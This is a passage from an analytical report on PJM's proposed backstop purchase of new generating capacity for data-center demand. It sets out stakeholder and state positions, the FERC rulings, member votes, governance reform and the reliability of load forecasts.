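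CPV also pointed to a deadline in PJM's connection process. In December 2026, developers with projects in the second group under the reformed system must sign connection agreements and put significant money at risk. Developers without financing might drop out then, and PJM would lose some of the plants closest to construction. CPV stood to gain from an early purchase, but the deadline also applied to its competitors.

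Most of the industry preferred to start with matching. MAREC Action, a renewable energy group, argued in February that private contracts let each buyer and seller divide the risks as they choose. It said that if PJM wrote one standard contract, strict terms would raise prices or drive developers away, and lenient terms might let plants come online late. PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, wanted PJM to buy power only if data centers and their suppliers failed to sign contracts. Advanced Energy United reported in July that "virtually all" stakeholders had preferred the April order.

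PJM moved the purchase to September anyway. CPV was in the minority on timing, and FERC's chair had criticized the later date. PJM accepted several of CPV's other requests, at least in part. In its May 27 paper, PJM attributed its revisions to feedback from the consultation.

| CPV's request in May | PJM's July filing |
|---|---|
| No matching period | Matching alongside the purchase |
| Start in September, awards in December | Accepted, but FERC's order later delayed it |
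| Opening deadline of June 2033 | June 2032, a year later than in April |
| Rank projects by delivery year and cost, favoring early ones | Accepted |
| Limit collateral and return half when a plant opens | Three years of the late charge, returned after a review a year after opening |

The postponement has brought back the problem CPV warned about. PJM now expects to announce the results in May 2027, so developers who reach the December decision point will have to commit money without knowing whether PJM will buy their capacity.

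CPV had also suggested that PJM could choose the plants first and settle who would pay later, since there was plenty of time before the first delivery year. FERC's September order made that impractical. All three issues it set for a hearing concerned who would pay or how to guarantee payment.

### Should utilities stand behind 15-year commitments?

In April, PJM planned to bill electric distributors for the purchase. In the May poll, 61% of respondents could accept this plan, and 67% could accept billing load-serving entities. But several utilities objected to taking on the commitments.

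PPL said that distributors in states with retail competition often don't buy capacity for the data centers they connect. They cannot make a data center buy power from them, and state law bars them from taking on the risk of power prices. AES, which owns an Ohio utility as well as power plants, objected to a huge liability backed by "only a promise to charge the Data Center."

Dominion saw some sense in involving distributors. They give PJM the forecasts of new large loads but usually don't have to supply the capacity, so they have no financial stake in whether a forecast is too high. But Dominion thought PJM's solution would turn distributors into middlemen who needed commercially sensitive information from their customers.

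Some power producers preferred billing distributors because distributors would still be there in 15 years, which was also why utilities resisted the role. Geronimo Power, a developer, argued that a retail supplier might lose a data center to a competitor within five years, or default. NRG, which owns retail suppliers as well as power plants, could accept billing suppliers if the charge followed the data center's meter. It also wanted a rule for data centers that never opened.

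PPL warned in its comments that, under the April plan, distributors might cut their targets to zero to avoid being left with the cost. If enough had done so, PJM would have had little left to buy. In May, PJM took the final decision on quantity away from distributors and moved the bill to load-serving entities. This met the utilities' main objection, but the collateral PJM then required from load-serving entities became one of the issues at FERC.

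### Which resources should compete?

In a poll, 67% of respondents opposed PJM's proposed definition of new supply. Under that definition, a resource would have needed new equipment, a higher maximum output and new rights to deliver capacity to the grid. A simpler test, requiring additional accredited capacity that did not come from a change in ratings, had 71% support.

Companies disagreed most about existing plants:

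- Constellation called the definition too narrow. With the power producers Vistra and Earthrise, it proposed admitting upgrades, reopened plants and some existing plants whose costs exceeded the top of PJM's demand curve.
- Talen, another power producer, wanted to include plants that switched fuels instead of closing.
- CPV and the American Clean Power Association, which represents renewable and storage companies, opposed paying to keep existing plants open.
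- Geronimo warned that existing plants might leave the ordinary market for better-paid contracts, leaving their present customers short.

61% of respondents opposed buying from existing plants as well as new ones. PJM agreed with them in excluding delayed retirements and fuel switching, but it allowed physical expansions and some reopened plants.

Clean energy developers lost a different argument, over equipment that uses spare room in an existing plant's grid connection, such as a battery at a solar farm. PJM would count such a battery in a private contract but exclude it from the central purchase. The American Clean Power Association called this exclusion a "category error." The association has a good case, because the purchase pays only for accredited capacity, and a battery adds the same amount whether or not it shares a connection. Sharing a connection can also make the battery quicker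 to build.

Advanced Energy United's *Amid Unprecedented Demand Growth, PJM Readies Ambitious Response* raised the broader concern that PJM's plans might lock in large fossil fuel plants. It cited a study by the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics in which a mix of renewables, storage, flexible demand and transmission technology made outages 97% less frequent in 2030 than under business as usual. The study assumed a far larger build-out across the region than this purchase could pay for.

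Demand-response companies, which pay customers to cut their power use, objected mainly to the paperwork PJM required. Voltus complained that PJM wanted signed customer contracts from these companies but only plans and preliminary agreements from power plant developers. It said customers could not realistically sign 15-year contracts that began three years later. PJM kept most of the customer-contract requirement in its August draft.

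Calibrant Energy wanted PJM to accept additional cuts from customers already in its demand response programs. For example, a 50 MW site that had promised to cut 25 MW might invest in equipment to cut the other 25 MW. PJM's final rules allow this if the site adds a generator or battery. During the July 2 heat wave, when PJM's demand reached a record 168,158 MW, 5,000 to 6,000 MW of demand response helped meet the peak, according to a PJM estimate reported by Advanced Energy United.

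PJM also had to decide how much weight to give a plant's opening date. In the poll, 83% of respondents said they could support giving priority to early plants. Zenobe, a battery developer, warned that this would turn a competition on cost into a "first-available" auction, favoring expansions at existing plants over new ones. Talen wanted a formula that weighed price against timing. PJM instead chose a strict ranking by delivery year.

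### How much risk should sellers carry?

Developers objected strongly to paying for rating changes they could not control. Under one version in the poll, a seller would promise a fixed amount of accredited capacity and pay a charge if PJM later lowered the plant's rating, with no right to buy replacement capacity. Only 11% could support it. EDF Renewables said it would not take part on those terms, and Zenobe said banks would not finance batteries under them.

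The developer Bluebird Solar offered a compromise in which sellers would lose payment for any missing capacity but owe no further penalty. PJM's July rules work much the same way once a plant is open. Dominion had argued that sellers should still face charges when their ratings fell, as they do in the ordinary market.

The change makes projects easier to finance, but it leaves customers to replace any capacity lost to lower ratings.

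On collateral, 87% opposed keeping the same amount in place for the whole commitment, and 96% supported reducing it as the risk fell. The American Clean Power Association said that banks limit how much credit they issue to a developer, so collateral leaves less for construction loans at the worst moment. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative, a group of customer-owned utilities, disagreed, saying that PJM had little experience managing financial risks more than three years ahead and should set firm requirements at the start.

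PJM sided with the developers. Its lower collateral requirement removed a barrier for smaller companies, but it also made abandoning a project cheaper.

### Would long contracts for a few sellers hurt the others?

Owners of existing plants worried that PJM would create two classes of power plant, with the new ones receiving guaranteed prices and the rest depending on a yearly auction. Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative that owns plants, warned in February that this could push existing plants into early retirement. In May, Constellation added that developers might stop building for the ordinary market and wait for the next backstop.

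The risk to existing plants depends largely on the price cap. Without one, filling the July shortfall exactly would lower the auction price from about $555/MW-day to $444. The owner of 1,000 MW of existing gas turbines, with 790 MW of accredited capacity to sell, would then lose:

790 MW × ($555 − $444) × 365 days ≈ $32 million a year

With the cap at $325, the owner would lose nothing, because the price would stay at the cap either way. But the cap now runs only through 2029/2030, and many of the new plants would open after that.

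That loss is a weak reason not to buy new capacity, since any new plant reduces the premium that existing owners earn from a shortage. Constellation has a stronger point about developers, who have less reason to build based on one-year prices if they expect PJM to offer long contracts whenever supply runs short.

The American Clean Power Association suggested that the selected plants enter later auctions at a price linked to their contracts, so that they would not push down the clearing price. PJM requires them to offer at zero instead.

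Invenergy, a developer, had warned against speculative buying and urged PJM to limit the purchase to the measured shortfall, which PJM did. In July, PJM's board also decided to exclude later data centers that lack new supply from future auctions. That makes another backstop less likely, but it removes demand that existing plants could have served.

### The market monitor's alternative

PJM's independent market monitor, the firm Monitoring Analytics, wanted to separate data centers from other customers much more completely. It presented Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed backstop auction design V3* (2026) on May 5 and a revised version, Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed backstop auction design V5* (2026), on June 10. The June proposal would work as follows:

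1. PJM would remove data centers that were not operating by June 1, 2026 from the base auctions for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030.
2. Each of these data centers would either bring its own new power plant or bid for 15 years of capacity in a separate auction, including its share of reserves. The auction would cover data centers as small as 5 MW.
3. PJM would match the winning bidders with new plants in the same part of the grid, and the two sides would sign standard contracts with each other.
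4. A data center that did neither could connect only if PJM could cut its power.

The companies' bids would set the quantity in the separate auction, so PJM would not need to forecast data center demand for it. Utilities and other customers would provide no guarantees. If a data center closed, its supplier would bear the loss or recover it under its contract with the data center. The monitor objected that PJM's plan left this risk with other customers, in addition to the $23 billion in capacity costs it said data centers had already imposed on them.

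The proposal gives the clearest answer to who should pay, but it would make some plants harder to finance. A bank might lend against 15 years of payments from Amazon but not from a newly formed data center company.

The monitor also defined supply more narrowly than PJM, excluding demand response and all upgrades to existing plants. New plants would have to match a data center's use hour by hour, which would rule out solar farms without batteries. They would also have to run whenever they physically could, even when cheaper electricity was available. In most hours, this would burn fuel without improving reliability.

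PJM did not adopt the design, and it kept forecast data centers in the July auction. But the board moved partway toward the monitor's position by deciding to exclude data centers that arrive later.

### The June 30 votes

PJM's *Agenda* (2026) listed 13 versions of the purchase for members to vote on, and they could support more than one. PJM calculates the percentage of yes votes in each of five member groups, excluding abstentions, and averages the five results. A proposal needs an average of two-thirds to pass. The staff's plan received about 30%, according to PJM's *Supplemental Voting Results* (2026).

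| Sector | Yes | No | Abstained | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use customers | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| Transmission owners | 3 | 7 | 0 | 30.0% |
| Generation owners | 8 | 7 | 2 | 53.3% |
| Electric distributors | 2 | 15 | 3 | 11.8% |
| Other suppliers | 6 | 5 | 4 | 54.5% |
| Total | 19 | 51 | 9 | 29.9% (weighted) |

The industry split over the plan. CPV, Invenergy and Talen supported it, while Constellation and NRG opposed it. Dominion's Virginia utility voted yes, but PPL and Exelon voted no. Amazon's energy company also voted no. Among demand-response firms, Enel X voted for the plan and Voltus voted against it.

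Only one of the 13 plans passed. The Data Center Coalition, which is the industry's trade association, sponsored it with a group of utilities that included Dominion, Duke, Exelon, PPL and several cooperatives. *PJM divided over data center response ahead of key actions* (Aton, 2026) described the plan as "pushed by the hyperscalers' industry group." Hyperscalers are the biggest cloud computing companies.

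| | PJM staff, June | Data Center Coalition and utilities | Market monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The whole auction shortfall | What buyers sign up for | What data centers bid for, plus reserves |
| Who pays | Load-serving entities | Load-serving entities, which bill large loads | Data centers |
| Location of supply | Anywhere in PJM | Relatively near the large loads | Same part of the grid |
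| Price limit | $555/MW-day for each offer | Average of $555/MW-day | Based on the cost of a new gas turbine |
| Result | Failed | Passed | Failed |

Utilities and other load-serving entities, and possibly data centers themselves, would tell PJM how much power to buy for them. The coalition said this would keep PJM from buying too much and shifting costs to other customers, Utility Dive reported. It also suited the sponsors, since data center companies could choose how much to pay for and utilities would not have to cover demand that nobody had signed up to serve.

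PJM members rejected all 11 proposals for cutting power to data centers. The market monitor's proposal won 16 of 17 votes from end-use customers but only 2 of 15 from generation owners and none from transmission owners, according to PJM.

FERC's chair, Swett, had also asked PJM to poll its members on questions FERC had written, a step Advanced Energy United called unprecedented. The questions covered state authority over power cuts, the registry of large loads and the purchase's effect on ordinary auctions. PJM discussed the poll at the June 30 meeting, and voting closed on July 10.

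The board rejected the coalition's voluntary approach in July, though Conboy acknowledged that the plan had "several constructive elements." The board's version used the same average price limit but left out the requirement to buy supply near the data centers.

FERC's later decisions strengthened the case for both sides. In October it rejected most of the rule that would have created a consequence for data centers that don't sign up. A voluntary purchase needs such a consequence, so the decision supports the board's doubts about relying on subscriptions. But because PJM was buying capacity for customers who had not asked for it, it had to decide who would pay, and FERC suspended the purchase partly over that question. Under the coalition's plan, PJM would have known who had agreed to pay before it bought anything.

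## How did states and consumer advocates respond?

State officials wanted PJM to buy new capacity and make data centers pay for it, but governors and utility commissions disagreed about how fast to move. After PJM filed its plan in July, consumer advocates from four states and the District of Columbia asked FERC to reject it.

PJM can file rules without the states' approval, but it needs their help to carry out the plan. In February, PJM (2026) told the governor of Illinois and a former governor of New Jersey that any plants it selected would still have to be sited, permitted and built, and that this was "firmly in the states' hands." A state that disliked the plan could delay the plants, and a state that set no special rates for data centers could leave households paying part of the bill.

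### What the governors asked for and what they got

The April plan differed from the governors' January request on three main points. By July, PJM had moved closer to the governors' position on all three.

| | Governors, January | PJM, April | PJM, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the purchase | By September 2026 | March 2027 | September 30, 2026 |
| Who gets PJM's bill | Load-serving entities with new data centers that lack new supply | Electric distributors | Load-serving entities in areas with data center growth |
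| Whether PJM would buy | Yes, through an auction | Only if private contracts and flexible data centers left a gap | Yes, to fill the auction shortfall, minus new supply under private contracts |

Some governors had added to their request in an April 9 letter, shortly before PJM presented the April plan to its members. The PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026), a group the states had formed to deal with PJM, preferred that PJM charge new data centers directly. If PJM couldn't, the group wanted it to charge only load-serving entities with new data centers. The group made an exception for states like Virginia, where one utility supplies most customers and the state commission may already have a separate rate for large users. The governors of Delaware, Illinois, Indiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania and Virginia signed the letter, along with Washington's mayor.

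The signatories also wanted PJM to protect customers from the cost if data centers defaulted or PJM bought too much power. In its May 5 letter, PJM returned much of that task to the governors, who had promised in January to make data centers pay through state rates. The governors still had a reasonable argument, because a state can more easily assign the charge to data centers if PJM's bill shows which customers caused it.

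The letter also asked PJM to remove new data centers from the base auction, starting with 2028/2029. PJM kept them in that auction, and the narrower exclusion its board chose in July would start a year later.

### Why the commissions wanted to wait

The Organization of PJM States (OPSI) represents the utility commissions of 13 states and the District of Columbia. In OPSI's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Feedback* (2026), dated April 24, all 14 commissions supported PJM's plan to allow six months for private contracts before buying anything itself. They expected private deals to reduce PJM's own purchase and to show which data centers still lacked supply. The delay would also give states time to write rules for charging those data centers.

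Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, publicly demanded that PJM hold its auction in September and offer 15 years of price certainty, Advanced Energy United reported. He rejected the idea that state energy policy had caused the shortage, saying, "State policy did not design the interconnection queue."

Governors answer to voters for high bills and possible blackouts, while the commissions must set the rates and hear the cases that follow. When PJM moved the purchase to September, the commissions lost the time they had asked for. FERC's suspension later restored most of that time.

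In March, before PJM published a plan, OPSI (2026) asked for an auction in which data centers would bid for the capacity they wanted and carry the risk themselves. PJM would run the auction but not be a party to the contracts, and other customers would be "fully insulated from risk." Twelve commissions supported this position, which resembles the voluntary plan that PJM's members endorsed in June and the board rejected.

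### The dispute over cutting off data centers

The states reacted most sharply to a change that PJM's staff made on June 18. Until then, the staff had planned to make "connect and manage" mandatory across the region. The new version let each state decide whether to have such a rule.

On June 24, the PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026) wrote that the change "abdicates PJM's responsibility" and asked PJM to restore the mandatory rule. The governors objected that PJM was giving states new duties while resisting their requests for a formal role in its decisions. They warned that if PJM would drop a rule it had called essential because of a threat of litigation, anyone could change its plans by threatening to sue.

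Six days later, OPSI (2026) told PJM's board that 14 separate state rules could slow data center connections and make emergencies more frequent. Data centers might also choose the states least likely to cut them off or require new supply. OPSI supported the large-load registry but said it could not replace a regional rule.

The two groups did not always have the same states behind them.

| | Governor signed April 9 letter | Governor signed June 24 letter | Commission backed March position | Commission backed June 30 statement |
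|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Jersey | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maryland | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virginia | Yes | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| Ohio | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Virginia's split matters most because the state has the largest share of the expected data center growth. Its governor, Abigail Spanberger, asked for mandatory cuts, but its commission, which would have had to choose the customers who would lose power, did not join the request. Ohio's governor, by contrast, signed neither letter, while an Ohio commissioner, Dennis Deters, was president of OPSI.

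The board restored the mandatory rule in July, and the states' objections may well have influenced that decision. In October, FERC rejected most of the rule, partly because it intruded on state authority, even though twelve commissions had asked PJM for a regional rule. The governors were right that PJM had changed course abruptly, but the mandatory rule did carry legal risk.

### New Jersey's case for charging data centers

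In August 2025, New Jersey's legislature asked the state's utility regulator to investigate whether PJM's capacity market was providing reliable power at the lowest cost. Average electricity bills in the state rose by 17% to 20% that year. Across PJM, capacity rose from 6.5% of the total cost of wholesale power in 2024 to 15.8% in 2025.

Lahvis and colleagues answered in August 2026 that the market had largely worked while demand grew slowly but no longer could. They recommended keeping the market and adding long-term contracts, but only a limited amount, because signing too many while construction costs are high could lock customers into high prices.

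They called the July version of PJM's plan a step in the right direction, but preferred private contracts to the central purchase because such contracts leave existing customers with less of the risk.

New Jersey would benefit from PJM's decision to allocate the backstop charge according to data center growth, because the state's expected share of that growth is much smaller than its share of total demand. But New Jersey accounts for 10% to 12% of PJM's peak demand and would still pay its share of ordinary capacity charges for the new plants. In the earlier illustration, those charges came to $810 million a year, of which New Jersey would pay roughly $81 million to $97 million.

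The regulator's staff set out several options for the state and for PJM.

| Option | Expected benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Require data centers to bring new supply | Data centers bear the cost if they don't use it | Data centers in other states can still raise New Jersey's prices |
| Cut power to data centers first | Protects other customers even if no plants are built | New Jersey data centers could lose power before those in other states |
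| Require retail suppliers to sign some long-term contracts | Steadier bills and more certain income for developers | Customers could be locked into high prices, and courts could object |
| Let utilities take part of their demand out of the base auction | More state control over supply | PJM and FERC would have to change the rules |
| Hold separate summer and winter auctions | Prices reflect when each plant is useful | Unlikely to attract enough new supply alone |
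| Hold the auction a year or less before delivery | More accurate demand forecasts | Less notice for owners deciding whether to close a plant |

New Jersey has already acted on the first two. A 2026 law, P.L. 2026, c. 32, requires or allows the regulator to carry out much of what the staff recommend for data centers. The law also lets data centers offset their demand by paying others to use less, much like the bill S.731. Lahvis and colleagues thought these programs might let New Jersey's distributors opt out of the backstop charge. PJM kept that opt-out in October but made its terms stricter.

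The staff consider a regional rule stronger than anything New Jersey can do alone, so FERC's October decision is a serious setback for their approach. They also point out that even under a regional rule, data centers that accept power cuts would still use electricity the rest of the time, which makes tight conditions more common and can raise energy prices for everyone.

In March, the president of New Jersey's regulator had already objected to PJM buying capacity for data centers whose power might be cut off, saying it raised everyone's costs and gave the data centers less reason to find their own supply. PJM answered on June 1 that excluding these data centers from its capacity purchases would let them get largely reliable service without paying for capacity, and would hide the need for new plants from investors. Eight weeks later, PJM's board took a position closer to New Jersey's.

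### Consumer advocates took their objections to FERC

Letters and speeches put pressure on PJM's board, but FERC has to consider formal protests before it rules. In Joint Consumer Advocates' *Protest, Motion to Reject, and Alternative Request for the Imposition of Conditions* (2026), six offices and organizations from Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and the District of Columbia asked FERC to reject the July filing or, if it would not, to impose conditions.

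Advocates had earlier supported parts of the effort. In February, Delaware's public advocate wanted the purchase to follow the January principles, according to PJM's *Stakeholder feedback on reliability backstop procurement* (2026). Illinois's attorney general and Maryland's People's Counsel, who represents residential customers, supported a large-load registry. But the joint group had wanted binding bids from data centers to determine how much to buy, and PJM used the auction shortfall instead.

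In its September order, FERC suspended the rules and questioned how PJM would divide the cost, but it did not reject the filing. That gave the advocates another chance to argue about cost allocation, the issue that mattered most to their clients.

On July 17, advocates from five states also complained to FERC that its order on connecting large loads failed to address who pays for wider grid upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). The backstop charge covers only capacity, so even if a state assigned all of it to data centers, households could still pay for transmission lines built to serve those data centers.

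State legislators shared this concern. In June, the PJM Legislators' Collaborative (2026), with members from 11 states and the District of Columbia, warned about costly interstate transmission connected with Virginia. It said customers in some states could subsidize those in others, and that construction could delay the benefits. This worry is reasonable because PJM decided to count new plants equally wherever they are in its territory.

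The legislators wrote again on July 31, saying the board's decision might not protect their constituents from high prices and unreliable power. Mills (2026) replied on August 10 that states make the final decision on allocating costs, and that PJM would not rerun past auctions. States do decide how to allocate costs in retail rates, but this authority does not help a state whose customers pay more because of data centers elsewhere.

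### The campaign for more say in PJM

States have made the most progress in organizing themselves. Utility Dive reported in September 2025 that states had no formal role in PJM's governance, unlike states in two other grid organizations, the Southwest Power Pool and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator. According to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, governors announced the Collaborative that month after a meeting in Philadelphia, seeking more influence over prices and reliability.

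OPSI turned this into specific proposals in a formal filing with FERC. In OPSI's *Pre-Conference Comments of the Organization of PJM States, Inc* (2026), which all 14 commissions approved on July 20, it made three main requests:

- PJM's board should be able to propose changes to its Operating Agreement, which contains the energy market and transmission planning rules, without the approval of two-thirds of its members.
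- When the commissions agree on a change to the capacity rules, PJM should have to file it with FERC on their behalf.
- PJM's tariff should recognize the Governors' Collaborative and give it a way to raise issues even if members object.

The second request would most affect a plan like the backstop. In New England, the states or the grid operator's members can require the operator to file their proposal, though it can also file its own. Under a similar rule in PJM, the commissions could have put their six-month matching period before FERC alongside the board's September purchase.

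States have a strong role in the Southwest Power Pool, but one objection to copying that in PJM is that utilities in the Southwest Power Pool's states still own their power plants. Many PJM states gave up that system and rely on the market. OPSI argues that this makes a formal role for those states more important, since they depend on market rules they can't write. It also notes that none of PJM's more than 1,000 voting members has a duty to represent the public interest.

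On September 30, PJM's members endorsed a weaker plan that a group of companies had drafted. The advocacy newsletter Power Play NJ (2026) said in *Corporate PJM members shoot down consumer advocate proposal to reform grid operator* that the plan gave states more voice but let the companies block proposals that states wanted to take to FERC. The changes also disappointed officials and advocates in the region, according to Maryland Matters' *Maryland officials say changes to electric grid governance aren’t enough* (2026). Members had rejected a proposal from PJM's management that would have given states a direct route to FERC on capacity issues.

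Eight days after the vote, all 13 governors and Washington's mayor signed an agreement formally establishing the Collaborative. The signers included the governors of Ohio and the other states that had not joined the spring letters. The agreement gives them a common organization but no power over PJM's rules. Knapp (2026), in *Governors unite to demand accountability from power grid operator PJM*, reported that Illinois's JB Pritzker accused PJM of putting "profits over people" and that New Jersey's Mikie Sherrill called for coordinated action across party lines.

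### Could states secure their own power?

Some utilities want to own power plants again in states that had separated generation from local service. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in its early 2026 analysis *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* that these utilities cited PJM's auction results as their main argument for state approval. R Street doubted that argument because PJM had just lowered its near-term demand forecast. If a state let a utility build a plant and recover the cost through regulated rates, customers would bear the risk that demand never arrived.

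At that stage, the utilities were still asking for permission. In New Jersey they would probably need a new law, because the state's 1999 restructuring act separated generation from the utilities' regulated business and bars the regulator from setting the price of generation.

New Jersey is doing more to support supply that others own. It has programs for batteries and solar power, and in April 2026 Sherrill signed a law to remove permitting obstacles to new nuclear plants. The regulator's staff recommend going further by requiring retail suppliers to sign long-term contracts.

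Courts struck down New Jersey's 2011 program, and the staff advise that any new program should neither set a capacity price nor require plants to sell in PJM's auction. Under such a program, if a contracted plant failed to sell its capacity in the auction, customers could pay for both the plant and the replacement capacity PJM bought.

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro was aligning the state with part of PJM's plan, the effort to make data centers bring their own power, according to Canary Media's *PJM wants data centers to bring their own power. Pennsylvania’s on it*. Such a state policy could matter more now that FERC has rejected most of PJM's regional rule.

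### Threats to leave

In September 2025, Shapiro and Virginia's then-governor, Glenn Youngkin, also warned that their states could leave PJM if it did not change within months, according to Particle.news' *11 Governors Launch PJM Collaborative, Press for Faster Reforms or Possible Exit*. WCBM's *Rising electric bills fuel debate over Maryland’s role in PJM* reported that by June 2026, energy leaders in Maryland were questioning whether membership still served consumers.

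More than a year after the first threats, none of the three states had publicly begun a formal exit. Pennsylvania instead joined the October agreement to reform PJM from within, as did Virginia, now under Spanberger.

Leaving PJM would be difficult for a state because the utilities that own its transmission lines would have to withdraw, and the backstop would add exit charges. The state would still need enough power for its data centers and households, and it would face the same long waits for turbines and permits. The threat to leave is therefore more useful for winning concessions than for quickly solving the shortage.

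## How much of the forecast demand is real?

Nobody can know yet how much of the forecast demand is real, because much of the growth PJM expects by 2028 comes from unfinished data centers. In July 2025, data centers used slightly more power than PJM had forecast for that summer. But in autumn 2026, utilities lowered their forecasts of new large loads, and Jefferies analysts said the central purchase could shrink from 6,831 MW to as little as 630 MW. PJM has not confirmed that figure and plans to set the final target in April 2027.

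### From a utility's report to PJM's requirement

PJM forecasts ordinary demand itself and relies on utilities to report new large loads. It asks electric distributors and load-serving entities for these figures in July, receives them in September and publishes its forecast in January (Mooney, 2025, *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*).

For the 2026 forecast, PJM sorted the reported projects by how committed the customer was. It called a project "firm" if the customer had signed an agreement for electric service or a construction commitment with the utility. Only firm projects could affect the capacity auction. For most utilities, PJM excluded demand from non-firm projects in forecast years before 2030 and counted no more than half of it after that.

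PJM also reduced the size of many requests. Unless a utility had evidence for a different figure, PJM assumed a data center would use 70% of the capacity it asked for and take at least three years to reach that level. The table applies those assumptions to a 1,000 MW request, with demand growing at a steady pace. The last column uses the July auction's ratio of about 0.94 MW of accredited capacity per megawatt of peak demand.

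| Time after opening | Demand in the forecast | Accredited capacity PJM needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 233 MW | 219 MW |
| 2 years | 467 MW | 439 MW |
| 3 years | 700 MW | 658 MW |

"Firm" means slightly different things in different zones. Exelon's utilities, including Commonwealth Edison, reported projects with a construction commitment and a deposit. In four other zones, PJM accepted projects that had a contract or were under construction. It accepted Dominion's own demand model because the result did not exceed the total demand under contract. All of these tests require some commitment from developers, but even a project with a signed contract can open late, use less power than planned or be canceled.

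### How PJM can count one project twice

Suppose a developer wants to build one 500 MW data center and applies to utilities in Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania to see which can connect it first. Even if all three report the request accurately, PJM receives 1,500 MW of demand for a 500 MW project. Altoona Mirror's *Pa. power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) calls these duplicate requests "ghost projects."

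Confidentiality agreements make duplicate requests harder to find because they may bar a utility from telling PJM who its customer is. In a December 2025 letter to Maryland's consumer advocate, Mills (2025), then chair of PJM's board, described a proposal to make utilities ask customers about duplicate requests inside and outside PJM. Utilities would also have to make sure their confidentiality agreements let them share the details with PJM.

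The rules are stricter for the 2027 forecast. PJM (2026) now asks about each project's owner, location, permits and control of its site, and lets states review the submissions informally. According to Bobbio (2026), PJM also hired Charles River Associates to check the utilities' figures. The consultancy is also preparing its own data center forecast, which Stover and Patria (2026) described as combining project-level information with wider market analysis.

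Counting only firm projects should remove most duplicates, since few developers will sign contracts and pay deposits in three places. Some may still sign with two utilities and cancel the slower one, which is reasonable if opening a year earlier is worth far more than a lost deposit.

PJM can also count demand twice if a utility reports growth that PJM's economic model already includes. To avoid this, PJM left out an electric vehicle battery plant in northern Illinois and some manufacturing that Duke had reported.

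### Why the forecast rose for 2030 and fell for 2028

In 2023, PJM forecast a summer peak of about 158 GW for 2030. Its January 2026 forecast for the same year was 183 GW, 25 GW higher.

For the years closest to the auctions, however, PJM's January 2026 forecast was lower than its forecast a year earlier. PJM cut the summer 2027 peak by about 4 GW and the summer 2028 peak by 4.4 GW, Utility Dive reported. The 2027 cut came a month after the auction for 2027/2028 and reduced that year's shortfall from 6.6 GW to about 2.6 GW. By PJM's own figures, the shortage that prompted the emergency plan had therefore shrunk by more than half before the governors and the White House announced their principles.

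PJM used the lower forecast for summer 2028 in the July auction, which still fell 6,831 MW short. With the older forecast, the shortfall would have been about 4,100 MW larger.

Large loads account for only part of these reductions. PJM cut its summer 2026 forecast by 0.7% because of large loads, 0.5% because of a weaker economic outlook and 0.1% because of electric vehicles.

Utilities had asked PJM to include much more. *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's residential customers, puts the total requested at about 60 GW of new large loads by 2030, compared with 33 GW in the previous forecast. The US Department of Energy had estimated that data center demand would grow by 50 GW nationwide by 2030, including about 15 GW in PJM.

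The office also compared the cost of the requests with technology companies' spending. The 32 GW that utilities requested for 2028 would cost nearly $1 trillion at about $30 billion per gigawatt, while the biggest technology companies were reportedly on track to spend $325 billion across the US in 2025. Those companies have raised their spending sharply since then, so this comparison is weaker now. The office's point about incentives still holds because utilities earn a regulated return on transmission lines they build for new loads, and their other customers carry much of the risk if the loads never arrive.

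PJM concluded that national projections supported up to about 30 GW of data center growth in its territory between 2025 and 2030, rather than 60 GW. Even 30 GW is twice the department's estimate. Mooney's presentation supports a high figure by noting that PJM already had about 40% of US data centers and that the large number of firm projects suggested its share might grow.

### What would have to happen for the target to fall to 630 MW?

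Howland reported on November 3 that Jefferies based its low figure on the utilities' reduced forecasts. When PJM refiled its plan on October 29, PJM Inside Lines said only that PJM would recalculate the shortfall with updated information.

A fall from 6,831 MW to 630 MW is a reduction of 6,201 MW in accredited capacity. If lower demand accounted for all of it, the forecast peak would have to fall by about 6,600 MW:

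6,201 MW ÷ 0.94 ≈ 6,600 MW

That cut would equal almost three-quarters of the large-load growth PJM expected in the participating areas between the summers of 2026 and 2028, which its August cost shares imply was about 9,000 MW. Private contracts for new supply or weaker ordinary demand could account for some of the difference. Jefferies also presented 630 MW as the low end of the possible range, not as its expected result.

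On July 30, Exelon told investors that its "high probability" projects had fallen from 18 GW at the end of 2025 to 11 GW, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026). PJM can't simply subtract those 7 GW from its target, because many of the projects may have been due after 2028. Exelon's largest data center market, the Commonwealth Edison zone, accounted for only 887 MW of the July target.

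The utilities' figures are also not final. According to PJM's *Manual 19* (2026) presentation, PJM will complete its own adjustments in November or December and publish the new forecast in January 2027, before it sets the target.

### Did utilities lower their forecasts to avoid the bill?

In response to the April plan, Jefferies predicted that utilities would be cautious with their forecasts because households could bear the cost of buying too much, according to Developments Today's *PJM’s Latest Proposal Shows How Quickly Large-Load Growth Is Rewriting Power Planning*. Forecasts fell a few months later, but the timing only partly supports the prediction.

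The July cost rule based each area's share on the forecast PJM had published in January, so a utility could not reduce its share by reporting a lower number in September. PJM did not propose basing the shares on new reports until October, after utilities had submitted their September figures. Utilities may have expected such a change, particularly since the April plan had tied their bills to their own targets, but they had less financial reason to report low numbers in September than they do now.

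Exelon's announcement is also hard to explain as an attempt to avoid the charge. Utilities usually want to show investors as much growth as they can justify, and Exelon reported less.

Stricter rules are at least as good an explanation. They had already helped lower PJM's January 2026 forecast before any utility faced a backstop charge. By September, utilities knew that states and an outside consultant would examine their projects, so they had reason to leave out the weakest ones. Maryland's advocate also said local approval for data centers was getting harder to obtain, which would delay some projects and stop others.

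PJM needs to know which explanation is right, because a smaller purchase has different consequences in each case.

| Why a project left the 2028 forecast | What happens to its demand | Effect of buying less |
|---|---|---|
| It was a duplicate or the developer canceled it | It never appears | Customers avoid paying for unneeded capacity |
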